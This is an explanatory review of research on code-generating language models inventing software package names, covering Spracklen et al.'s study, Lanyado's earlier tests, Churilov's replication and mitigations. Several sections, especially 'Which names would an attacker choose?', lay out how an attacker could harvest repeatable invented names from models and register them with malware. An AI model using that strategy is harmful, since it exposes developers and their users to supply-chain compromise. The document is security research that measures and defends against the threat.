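# Spracklen et al.'s study of package hallucinations by code-generating language models

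## What is a package hallucination, and how did the study count them?

A package hallucination occurs when a language model names a software package that does not exist. On its own, the mistake wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time, because trying to install a missing package produces an error. It becomes a security problem because anyone can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one, fill it with malicious code and wait for somebody to install it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models to measure how often models make this mistake. They found that 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist.

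### Packages, registries and installation

Most programs in Python and JavaScript rely on code that other people wrote. This code comes in packages, which developers download and install by name from a public online store called a registry. At the time of the study, Python's registry, PyPI, held about 573,000 packages, and JavaScript's, npm, held about 5.1 million. A developer who wants the numerical library NumPy types `pip install numpy`, and pip, Python's installer, downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name. The command `npm install` does the same for JavaScript. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of the same research, that uploads are anonymous and get no rigorous oversight.

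Installing a package can be enough to run its author's code. According to *Secure installs*, a page in pip's documentation, a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". npm, the JavaScript package manager, used to run a package's install scripts automatically. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs them only if the developer has explicitly allowed it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because code in a package also runs when a program loads the package, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains for Python, and people who install a package usually mean to load it.

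Invented packages are hard to count because the name used to load a package in code can differ from the name used to install it. A Python program that edits images often contains the line `import PIL`, but the command that installs the library is `pip install Pillow`. Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library called PIL and kept the import name so that existing users could switch easily. PyPI enforces no link between the two kinds of name, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* contains a warning against installing a package called `foo` just because some code contains `import foo`. A count of package hallucinations needs package names, but a program's import statements give import names. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, worked from import statements and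 needed a hand-curated table to match import names to package names. Spracklen and colleagues instead asked the models for the package names.

### The attack

Spracklen and colleagues illustrate the attack with an attacker, a model, a registry and an ordinary user. The attacker asks the model for code and gets a program that relies on a package X. The attacker searches the registry, finds no package with that name, and publishes one containing malicious code. Later, the user makes a similar request, and the model again produces code that relies on X. The user installs X, including the malicious code. If the attacker hadn't registered the name, the installation would have failed with an error message that would have made the user hesitate.

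The authors assume that the user trusts the model and installs the packages it names without adequate checking. They also assume that the attacker can use the same models as the victim but cannot retrain or otherwise alter them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or to the company that made the model, and only has to ask the model many questions and look up the packages it names. However, the attack works only if the model gives the victim the same invented name that it gave the attacker.

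Attackers have long used a related trick on package registries called typosquatting, in which they register a near-miss of a popular name (`reqeusts` for `requests`, say) and wait for someone to mistype or misread it. The false name therefore has to look like a real one. In a package hallucination, the model makes the error, and the user may copy the name perfectly. The name also need not resemble that of any popular package, so a search for lookalikes can miss it.

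Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, named the practice "slopsquatting", according to The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025). The word comes from "slop", a common insult for AI output. Hillah and colleagues say it was coined in April 2025 and credit Andrew Nesbitt with spreading it. The study was last revised in March 2025, before the word existed.

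### Lanyado's tests

The idea goes back to at least June 2023, when Bar Lanyado, a security researcher then at Vulcan Cyber, described "AI package hallucination" in the post *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* Lanyado (2023) took popular "how to" questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, put them to ChatGPT and then asked for further packages that would also do the job. ChatGPT recommended at least one package that nobody had published in response to more than 40 of the 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. It did the same for more than 80 of the 227 questions about Python. Together, these are about 28% of the questions.

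Lanyado also demonstrated the whole attack. ChatGPT had recommended an npm package called `arangodb`, which did not exist. Lanyado published a package under that name, then asked ChatGPT a similar question as the victim and got the same recommendation. When installed, the package sent the computer's name and the location of its files to Lanyado, but did nothing more harmful.

In March 2024, Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported a larger test, which put 47,803 questions across five programming languages to four models and told them to say when they did not know the answer. The hallucination rates were 24.2% for GPT-4, 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 29.1% for a Cohere model and 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro. (Spracklen and colleagues swap the two GPT figures.) Some of the invented names were of no use to an attacker. Go has no central registry, and many of the invented Go packages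 pointed to web domains or user accounts that already had owners. In .NET, many invented names began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft.

In that post, Lanyado described how models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. The AI platform Hugging Face had a command-line tool of that name, but it came inside a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package as `huggingface-cli`, and a second package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, `huggingface-cli` received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado judged authentic. A research project at the Chinese company Alibaba included instructions for installing it in its README, the project's introductory file.

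This is good evidence that people will install a package that has no legitimate reason to exist, but weaker evidence about why they do. Someone who knew the tool only by its command could have guessed the wrong package name without a model's help, and download counts do not distinguish those installs from ones that followed a model's suggestion.

### The study and its prompts

Lanyado had tested only commercial models, and Spracklen and colleagues wanted a broader count. Four of the six authors, Joseph Spracklen, Raveen Wijewickrama, A H M Nazmus Sakib and Murtuza Jadliwala, were at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Anindya Maiti was at the University of Oklahoma and Bimal Viswanath at Virginia Tech. The project began in February 2024. The group posted a first version of the paper on 12 June 2024, before Viswanath was listed as an author, and revised it on 24 September 2024 and 2 March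 2025. The paper appeared in August 2025 in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security, where the group won a Distinguished Paper Award.

Spracklen et al. considered publishing harmless packages under invented names, as Lanyado had done, but decided that this would mislead people and undermine the registry. They rely instead on the `huggingface-cli` episode as proof that the attack can work.

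Existing sets of coding problems were too small for the study (HumanEval, a widely used one, has 164), so the authors built two collections of prompts. One came from Stack Overflow, where users tag questions by subject. The authors picked 240 tags that each had more than 5,000 questions and some relevance to Python or JavaScript, then took the 20 most upvoted questions under each tag, for a total of 4,800. They did this once for questions from 2023 and once for all earlier years, so each language got 9,600 prompts. Splitting the questions by date let them test whether newer subjects led to more invented names.

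The authors built the other collection from the registries, starting with the official descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages for each language. They gave these descriptions one at a time to Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, with instructions to write a one-sentence coding task that would do what the package does. One resulting prompt was a request for Python code that uses Selenium, a tool for automating a web browser, to fill in forms and check that the expected elements are on the page. After discarding packages without an English description, the authors had roughly 4,800 tasks per language. They doubled this collection too, with one set for packages popular in 2023 and one for those popular earlier.

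The Stack Overflow questions came from real people, and some need no code. The researchers kept these and told the models to reply "None" where that was the right answer. The tasks derived from packages cover far more obscure topics. Because of how they were written, nearly every one had a suitable package, so when a model invented a name, there was usually a real package it could have recommended.

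### Models and samples

Spracklen et al. chose their models mainly from EvalPlus, a public ranking of models by the correctness of their code, as it stood on 20 January 2024. Three were commercial OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo). The other 13 were open models, whose weights anyone can download, from families such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers ran compressed versions of the open models, which store their parameters at lower precision. They argue that the compression causes almost no loss of accuracy and that ordinary users also run such versions.

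Spracklen et al. ran the Python prompts on all 16 models and the JavaScript prompts on only 14, because the other two were specialised for Python. That makes 30 tests of 19,200 samples each, or 576,000 samples in all. For writing code, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0.7, the lower end of the 0.7 to 1 range they describe as the usual default.

### From code to package names

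Import statements were inadequate for identifying packages, so the researchers collected package names in three other ways. The most direct was to search each response for `pip install` or `npm install` and record the name that followed. An invented name in that position is the most dangerous kind, because a user who runs the command installs whatever an attacker has registered under that name. The models produced such commands unprompted in about 7% of their outputs, even though they were instructed to provide only code and to add explanation only when absolutely necessary.

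For the other two, the researchers went back to the model that had written the code. They showed it the sample and asked which packages were needed to run it, as a user might after the program failed because a package was missing. Separately, they gave it the original task without the code and asked which packages would be useful for solving it. They asked both questions for each of the 576,000 samples, for a total of 1,152,000 questions. They lowered the temperature to 0.01 for these questions, a setting at which a model gives almost the same answer every time.

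Both questions asked for a bare comma-separated list that began with a package name. The question about the code allowed "None" only when there was no code to look at. So if a model's program needed only the standard library (the modules that come with the language), the model had no permitted way to answer that nothing needed installing.

Nearly all of the data came from questions that asked models for package names. The counts that Spracklen and colleagues give for each model add up to 2.23 million package mentions, of which about 67,500, or 3%, came from install commands. The study's overall hallucination rate therefore mostly measures how models answer such questions. People do ask them, but that situation differs from one where a model gives an install command without being asked.

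### The rate

The authors then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. A name that was missing from the relevant list counted as a hallucination. The measure is a simple ratio:

**hallucination rate = mentions of packages missing from the registry ÷ all mentions of packages**

If a model answers a question with two real packages and one invented one, the hallucination rate for that answer is one third. Lanyado's 2023 tests would have counted the same answer as one question out of one with a hallucination, which is one reason to compare the two sets of percentages cautiously. The 2024 post gives percentages without defining the unit. Spracklen et al. count every mention, so an invented name that appears a thousand times adds a thousand to both the number of hallucinations and the total number of packages. The overall rate pools all mentions, so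 models that name more packages have more weight in it. Magicoder, an open model, named 122,057 packages in the Python test, while the larger WizardCoder 33B named 34,300.

Spracklen and colleagues call their result a lower bound. By January 2024, someone might already have registered some of the names that models invent, maliciously or not. Those names would be on the master list and count as valid, so the true number of inventions could only be higher. This reasoning is sound for that source of error, but it does not cover errors that inflate the count. For example, if a model answered with an import name or a standard-library module that the registry does not list, the study would count it as an invented package.

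## How often did the models invent packages, and did the same names come back?

Across all 30 tests, the models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%), the package did not exist. Many of these mentions repeated an earlier invented name, leaving 205,474 distinct ones.

Every model invented some packages. Spracklen and colleagues report an average hallucination rate of 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones. The highest commercial rate, 8.65% for GPT-3.5 in JavaScript, was still below the lowest open rate, 13.63% for the smallest DeepSeek model in Python. In the table, the number after an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

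| Model | Group | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | commercial | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | commercial | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 | commercial | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| DeepSeek 1B | open | 13.63% | 27.45% |
| WizardCoder 33B | open | 14.31% | 14.93% |
| DeepSeek 33B | open | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| CodeLlama 13B | open | 18.03% | 28.62% |
| CodeLlama 34B | open | 21.15% | 34.57% |
| CodeLlama 7B | open | 26.12% | 35.71% |

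Larger models did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. DeepSeek 1B had the lowest Python rate of any open model, but its rate was twice as high in JavaScript, where it did worse than the two larger DeepSeek models. CodeLlama 13B had a lower rate than the 7B and 34B versions in both languages.

The average hallucination rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript, and all 14 models tested in both languages did worse in JavaScript. Spracklen et al. say this is expected because npm holds nearly ten times as many packages as PyPI. But a larger registry could affect the rate in either direction. It gives a model more names to mix up, but it also makes a made-up name more likely to match a real package, which would lower the measured rate.

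### What the 19.7% is a share of

The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of models. The paper prints the counts behind each model's rate, and adding them up by group gives totals that the authors do not report themselves. The commercial models produced 19,683 invented mentions out of 386,227, or 5.10%. The open models produced 420,762 out of 1,849,415, or 22.75%. (These differ slightly from the authors' 5.2% and 21.7% because the authors averaged the percentages of the individual tests, so a model that named few packages counted as much as one that named many.) Open models accounted for 82.7% of all mentions, which is why the overall rate is so close to theirs:

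**(0.173 × 5.10%) + (0.827 × 22.75%) ≈ 19.7%**

If each group had supplied half of the mentions, the same error rates would have given an overall rate of about 13.9%. The 19.7% figure mostly reflects open models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was about 4%, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found roughly the same rate for five newer models.

The figure is also a share of package mentions, though people often misreport it as a share of code samples. *Slopsquatting, Typosquatting and the New Software Supply Chain Attacks*, an online article about the threat, gives it as "~20% of samples recommended packages that don't exist". The study doesn't report how many samples led to at least one invented name, and the number can't be worked out from the published totals. On average, each sample led to 3.9 package mentions, of which 0.76 were inventions. The share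 of samples affected would be 76% if no sample had produced more than one invention, but it could be far lower if the inventions came in clusters.

### Install commands and direct questions

The models invented packages less often in install commands, which contained about 3% of all package mentions, than elsewhere. The paper's counts add up to 67,552 mentions in these commands, of which 8,896, or 13.2%, were of invented packages. The difference comes entirely from the open models, whose rate was 14.4% in install commands and 22.75% overall. The commercial models' rate in install commands was 5.5%, slightly above their overall rate.

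It is hard to say why open models did better in install commands. They may write these commands mainly for packages whose installation instructions were common in their training data. The direct questions may also have led them to name a package even when no real one fit.

The results for the two prompt collections fit that second possibility. Questions from Stack Overflow gave a higher rate of invented packages than tasks derived from package descriptions in 29 of the 30 tests, sometimes by a wide margin. Mistral 7B's Python rate was 30.69% on the forum questions and 14.47% on the derived tasks. The derived tasks nearly always had a suitable package, whereas a model asked which packages would help with a forum question had to name something even if none was needed. If obscurity were the main cause of invention, the derived tasks would probably have had the higher rate, because they covered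 more obscure subjects.

### Recent topics

In all 16 Python tests, prompts about questions or packages popular in 2023 gave a higher hallucination rate than prompts about earlier ones. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its chart and summary both show higher rates for recent prompts.) The gap was small for some models. WizardCoder 33B's rate was 14.59% on recent prompts and 14.01% on older ones, and GPT-4 Turbo's two rates differed by 0.63 percentage points.

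Spracklen et al. attribute the gap mainly to stale training data, which lacks packages released after it was collected. The way they sorted the packages gives some reason to doubt this. They put any package that was among the most downloaded in both periods in the older set, so the recent set was missing many of the best-known packages. A model might do worse on the recent set because it covered less well-known packages.

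Churilov later ran the same prompts on five models from 2025 and 2026, for which 2023 was no longer recent. The 2023 prompts still gave higher hallucination rates than the other prompts in all five models, for both the forum questions and the derived tasks. Pooled across the models, the rates on the forum questions were 3.10% for the 2023 prompts and 2.28% for the others. On the derived tasks, they were 5.44% and 4.79%. Stale training data may have added to the gap in 2024, but it is a poor explanation for the gap in these newer models.

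### Did the names come back?

The attack depends on invented names coming back. To measure how often they do, Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled 500 prompts that had already led to an invented name, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often that name reappeared. They did this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and DeepSeek.

Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never came back. About 15% came back between two and nine times, so 58% came back more than once. All four models showed the same pattern, with peaks at zero and ten and few names in between.

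Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues report in *Special Delivery!*, a conference poster about the research, that the invented name was often the model's most probable output. This partly explains why the same names came back. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from possibilities that each have a probability. If a false name is the most likely continuation, the model will tend to produce it again whenever someone repeats the question, and making its choices less random will not help.

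The paper doesn't state the temperature used for this test, so it's unclear how well the 43% reflects ordinary use. If the test kept the main experiment's settings (0.7 for writing code and 0.01 for the questions about packages), much of the repetition was to be expected, since answers at 0.01 hardly vary.

Those settings could account for the two peaks. The question about the original task would have had the same wording in every run, so an invented name would almost always come back. The question about the code would have contained a newly written program each time, so a name that depended on some detail of the old program might never return. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't break the results down by question. If it is right, someone who asks for package recommendations in an ordinary chat, at a higher temperature, would see the same invented name less often than the test suggests.

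Every prompt in the repeat test had already led a model to invent a package, so the 43% applies only to names that a model has already invented. It is not the chance that a randomly chosen prompt will produce an invented name that comes back. The repeat runs also used identical prompts, whereas a victim is unlikely to type the attacker's question word for word. Spracklen et al. did not test rewordings. Lanyado did get the invented name `arangodb` from ChatGPT a second time by asking a similar question, but that was one case.

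### What the invented names were like

Spracklen and colleagues analyzed the invented package names only for Python, where the models had produced 76,489 distinct ones. Of these, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Real packages were much more widely shared across models, since most models have learned the popular ones.

That leaves roughly 14,500 Python names that at least two models invented. Some of this overlap probably arose because some models shared a base model. Four of the 16 models were versions of CodeLlama, for example, and WizardCoder 33B was a modified DeepSeek model. The overlap between models from unrelated companies may have been smaller.

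Spracklen et al. also found that models that named a greater variety of packages tended to have higher hallucination rates. The GPT models mostly recommended a smaller set of well-known packages and made the fewest errors. Spracklen et al. suggest that models should be more conservative when they recommend packages. This is sensible advice, but the correlation alone doesn't show that variety causes the errors, because it partly results from how variety is measured. Real recommendations often repeat the same popular names, while invented names tend to be new, so a model that invents more packages will usually name more distinct ones.

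Spracklen et al. measured edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) to see whether the invented names were misspellings of real packages. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. The typo `reqeusts` is two edits from `requests` because two letters have to change. Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` is four edits from the real `huggingface_hub`, one for the hyphen and three for the last three letters.

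For each invented name, the authors found the distance to the nearest of the 20,000 most downloaded Python packages:

| Edits to the nearest popular package | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

About a fifth of all the names were ten or more edits away. Simple misspelling therefore explains only a small part of the problem.

Popular accounts often treat the three bands as three kinds of mistake: typos, blends of real names and pure inventions. *Slopsquatting, Typosquatting and the New Software Supply Chain Attacks* describes 38% of the names as "plausible conflations of real package names" and 51% as "pure inventions". Even if the bands did match these kinds of mistake, the second figure would be wrong, because 48.6% of the names were six or more edits away and 51% were within five.

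The bigger problem is that edit distance cannot tell these kinds of mistake apart. `flask` and `numpy` have no letters in common, yet they are only five edits apart because both are short, so an unrelated five-letter name can land in the middle band. Adding `-client` to a real package's name takes seven edits, even though the new name is plainly based on the old one. Spracklen et al. partly encouraged the loose reading by suggesting that names three to five edits apart share a root word or concept, but they measured spelling and did not sort the names by how the models might have arrived at them.

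The invented names also look more original than they are because the study compared them only with the names of popular packages. A name one letter away from that of an obscure package would count as distant if no popular package had a similar name. Spracklen et al. limited the search partly to save computing time and partly because typosquatters have little to gain from imitating a package that hardly anyone uses.

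Few of the invented names belonged to packages that had been deleted from PyPI. Spracklen et al. expected many, since models might have learned the names before the packages were deleted. They identified 12,871 packages that had been available between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared. Only 133 of these matched invented names, accounting for 0.17% of the total.

Confusion between programming languages accounted for more of the invented names. Of the invented Python names, 6,705 (8.7%) belonged to real JavaScript packages. Eight other registries, for languages such as Rust, Ruby and PHP, together accounted for another 0.8%. Some of the JavaScript matches may be coincidences, because npm, the JavaScript registry, contains millions of names.

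### Which names would an attacker choose?

Typosquatters can work out promising names from a list of popular packages. Most of the invented names differ too much from those of popular packages to be guessed this way, so an attacker has to question the models and collect the names they produce. Since most names come from a single model, it makes sense to start with the model that the intended victims use. A low hallucination rate gives little protection. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in the study and still produced 4,840 mentions of invented packages from 38,400 code samples.

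The next step would be to discard the names that don't come back, which the repetition test suggests is easy, at least for identical prompts. Most names came back either every time or never, so a name that reappears in the first two or three repeat runs will probably keep reappearing.

*Package Hallucinations* describes each of the 205,474 distinct invented names as a potential malicious package. Anyone could have registered most of them, but few would have been worth registering. The average name had only 2.1 mentions in the whole study, and two mentions could have come from a single code sample, since the researchers asked two questions about each sample. An attacker would want names that a model produces in answer to many different requests, but the paper doesn't report how many of those there were.

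## Do the findings hold for newer models, and have attackers used them?

Newer models still hallucinate packages. In April 2026, Churilov gave the original prompts to five of them and got hallucination rates between 3.6% and 5.0%, close to those of the best models in 2024. Two doubts about the original count affect how much that comparison means.

### Standard-library modules

The first doubt is whether the study counted standard-library modules, such as Python's `os` and `json`, as inventions because PyPI doesn't list them.

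Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave eight small open models 1,000 Python tasks and asked which packages would help. When they checked the names against PyPI alone, 32.3% counted as invented. Adding Python's standard library to the list of valid names lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, to 24.7%, so nearly a quarter of the apparently invented names were standard library modules. In Ruby, the same error added only 2.2 points.

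It isn't clear whether the original study made this mistake. Spracklen and colleagues write that they compared every name with the registry lists, and they don't mention exempting the standard library. But Churilov, who reused the files they released, describes a list of modules built into Node.js and a list of known false positives for each language. If the Python list covered the standard library, the error would largely disappear.

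Churilov later searched 3,445 candidate invented package names from the replication for standard-library modules and found none. Churilov had already removed Python's standard library using a separate list, so the search shows only that the replication is free of the error, not that the 2024 study was.

Even in the worst case, the study's main contrast between open and commercial models would hold. The error can't have added 7.6 points to GPT-4 Turbo's Python rate, which was only 3.59%. The 13 open models averaged about 18.5% in Python, and subtracting the full 7.6 points would still leave them near 11%, well above the uncorrected commercial rates.

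The error is easy to avoid. The Python check in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, accepts standard-library modules as well as packages on PyPI. Other false alarms are harder to remove. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, a follow-up by two of the original authors and others, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) concede that a check against PyPI may mislabel real packages distributed elsewhere.

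### How often the code itself told users to install something

The second doubt is that only about 3% of the mentions in the original study came from install commands.

According to the published counts, the models' install commands named invented packages 8,896 times across 576,000 code samples. Each affected sample must include at least one of these mentions, so at most about 1.5% of samples contained a command to install a package that did not exist. The three commercial models produced 531 such mentions in 115,200 samples, which puts their limit at about 0.5%.

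The study's instruction to keep explanation to a minimum probably led the models to write fewer install commands, so ordinary chat answers may contain more of them. Still, a user who copied an install command from the code would have encountered an invented package far less often than one might expect from the headline rate of 19.7%.

### Churilov's replication

Churilov, an independent researcher, collected 199,840 outputs, one per prompt from each of five models. Four of the models were commercial (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and one, DeepSeek V3.2, was open.

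The figures here come from the fourth version of the paper, dated November 2026. The rates of 4.62% to 6.10% that still circulate come from earlier versions. For the new version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and checked whether each package had existed when the model named it. This lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098, mainly because 189 of those originally counted were correct import names of real packages.

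| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Outputs with an invented package | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages by share of mentions and the lowest by share of outputs. Much of this difference comes from its refusals, among which Churilov counted empty or otherwise unusable answers. A refusal contains no packages, so it doesn't affect the share of mentions, but it counts as an output without an invented package. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's outputs contained an invented package, and Haiku had the lowest share.

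In the original 2024 study, every open model did worse than every commercial one. The clearest change since then is that the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, falls between Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. But DeepSeek V3.2 is a frontier model, far larger than the open models of 2024, most of which people could run on their own hardware, so its result is little evidence of how smaller open models perform.

All five models hallucinated packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. This reverses the 2024 result, in which every model tested in both languages did worse in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming style better than Python's mixture of styles.

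The method may explain part of this reversal. Churilov took names from the code, and Python packages are often imported under a different name from the one used to install them. A table of about 1,157 common import names corrected many of these mismatches, but rarer ones still count as hallucinations. JavaScript code normally loads a package by its install name, so this error mostly affects Python.

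### Why the comparison with 2024 is loose

Churilov left out the two follow-up questions that had produced nearly all the package names in 2024 and examined only the models' first answers, including import statements and install commands. The replication's totals work out to about 0.7 package mentions per output, compared with 3.9 in the original study.

Results from the two prompt collections suggest that this matters. Stack Overflow questions nearly always produced higher hallucination rates than the derived tasks in 2024, but they produced lower rates for all five newer models. This fits the idea that the 2024 questions led models to name packages when none were needed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models changed as well.

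The five newer models have a pooled hallucination rate of roughly 4.4%, against 5.1% for the three commercial models of 2024. These figures don't establish a small, steady improvement because the methods differed. The newer models did not have to produce a list of packages, which may have lowered their rates, but taking names from import statements produces false alarms that the original method partly avoided.

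Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025, and this could have improved their results. Churilov did not write new prompts to test for this. GPT-5.4-mini's refusals could also have skewed its results, because the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

Churilov's tests ended in April 2026 and cover none of the models released since, except possibly DeepSeek's V4 Flash. DeepSeek's service returned an identifier for V4 Flash during the test period, so some of the answers recorded as V3.2 may have come from the newer model.

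### Small models

Package hallucination rates are still high among models small enough to run on one graphics card. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Even after they accounted for standard libraries, the overall rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen model, which invented 63.1% of the packages it named in Rust.

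These models were not new in 2026, and they answered direct requests for packages, as the models in the original study had. The results are therefore better evidence about small models than about progress since 2024. But they show that a developer who picks a small local model to save money or protect privacy can face a much higher hallucination rate than Churilov found in frontier models.

The measured rates also depend on the set-up. Both studies tested DeepSeek Coder models with roughly 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the original study, the smaller model had a lower package hallucination rate in Python, 13.6% against 16.6% for the larger one. Djire and colleagues got 35.6% for the smaller model and 12.6% for the larger one. In their tests, the larger model did better in each of the three families where they compared sizes, a pattern missing from the original study.

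Djire and colleagues also tried prompts that already contained a made-up package name, and hallucination rates rose by as much as 45 percentage points. An attacker could also exploit this by putting a false name in a web page or forum post that a user then pastes into a prompt.

### The names that all five models invented

The five models Churilov tested together invented 2,282 distinct package names. All five invented 104 of these, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Those 104 are under 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%.

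Names that several companies' models invent are valuable to an attacker because registering one can reach users of all those models. In the original study, 81% of the invented Python names came from only one model, so it made sense to target a particular model. The newer results suggest that an attacker would do better to query several models and keep the names they have in common. This would be cheap, since Churilov's entire experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees, including $11 for DeepSeek.

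Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of package names that both invented by the number that either invented. The average was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, had the highest overlap, 0.34. The two Claude models had one of the lowest, 0.18, even though Anthropic developed both.

Churilov offers two possible explanations but doesn't test them. The models may have learned from similar public text. If tutorials call a package by its import name or a nickname, several models can learn the same wrong name. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far, inventing a plausible name that fits a family of real packages.

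Of the 104 shared names, 54 are a single edit away from a registered package. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most invented names were far from any popular package, because Churilov compared the names with every package in the registries. With about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, some close matches will be coincidences.

But an attacker couldn't register all of these names. Four of the JavaScript names begin with a prefix that belongs to the organization behind Ember, a web framework, and npm lets only a prefix's owner publish under it. PyPI also blocks some names and rejects others as variants of existing ones. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier, longer list of more than 100 shared Python names and told Churilov that 41 were open to registration. Nobody has repeated this review for the corrected list. The team's result suggests that counts of invented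 names, including the 205,474 in the original study, can be considerably higher than the number an attacker could use.

### Has anyone registered the names?

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. This mistake let Churilov compare how often people registered the listed names and the other invented names, which had never been public.

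Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. Churilov's main comparison used names that exactly four of the models had invented, and matched the unpublished names with the published ones by length and by how often the models produced them. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

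The test found no sign that publication encouraged registration, but it was too small to rule this out. It could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have seen the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads, though there was also a public copy of the repository.

At least one of the registrations was malicious. Somebody published malware on npm under one of the unpublished names, and npm later replaced the package with a placeholder. Another of the 24 was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. The one registered name from the public list, which had also appeared in the paper, led to a package with no code.

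This is evidence that malware can appear under a name that models invent, but it doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model. People register new packages all the time, and some will happen to choose plausible names that a model has also produced. To test for coincidence, Churilov would have needed a control group of equally plausible names that no model had invented. A registration rate well below 1.1% in that group would suggest that people were choosing names because models produce them.

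It is also hard to judge from a registry entry why someone registered a package. Researchers and defenders register hallucinated names too, as Lanyado did with the harmless `huggingface-cli` package. Counting every such registration as an attack would exaggerate the threat, but a count limited to known malware would miss malicious packages that nobody has caught.

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the package names suggested by the five models had previously hosted malicious code, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The malware came before the test, and the attackers may have chosen the names for reasons unrelated to hallucination, such as their resemblance to popular packages. npm had put its own placeholders at the 13 npm names, which prevents other attackers from taking them. The 10 malicious Python packages were no longer on PyPI, but the models still recommended them.

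## What reduces package hallucinations, and at what cost?

Spracklen and colleagues consider it ineffective to check a model's package names against the registry and reject any that aren't listed, because an attacker can register an invented name, which will then pass the check. They add that the attacker can also write fake documentation and set up a convincing GitHub page, which could fool even a developer who investigates the package.

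A lookup just before installation catches only package names that don't exist, which would have caused a harmless error anyway because pip and npm can't install them. It misses the dangerous names, which are hallucinated ones that an attacker has already registered.

The lookup is more useful when the model first writes the name than later. An invented name can sit in a list of requirements or a README for months before anyone installs it, as `huggingface-cli` did in Alibaba's instructions. If the name is removed at once, an attacker who registers it later gains nothing from that copy. Most invented names are still unregistered when the model first writes them, since people registered only about 1% of Churilov's within six months.

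A list of known good packages is harder to defeat, because a newly registered package won't be on it. Spracklen and colleagues accept that this would work better but call it "a blunt and reactive approach" that needs constant checking and updating. The list would also block legitimate packages that are new or obscure. Popularity is an imperfect test for inclusion, because many people downloaded Lanyado's empty package.

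### Changing the settings

Spracklen et al. preferred to prevent models from inventing package names. They began by testing the settings that control how a model chooses its words, using Python code generated by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

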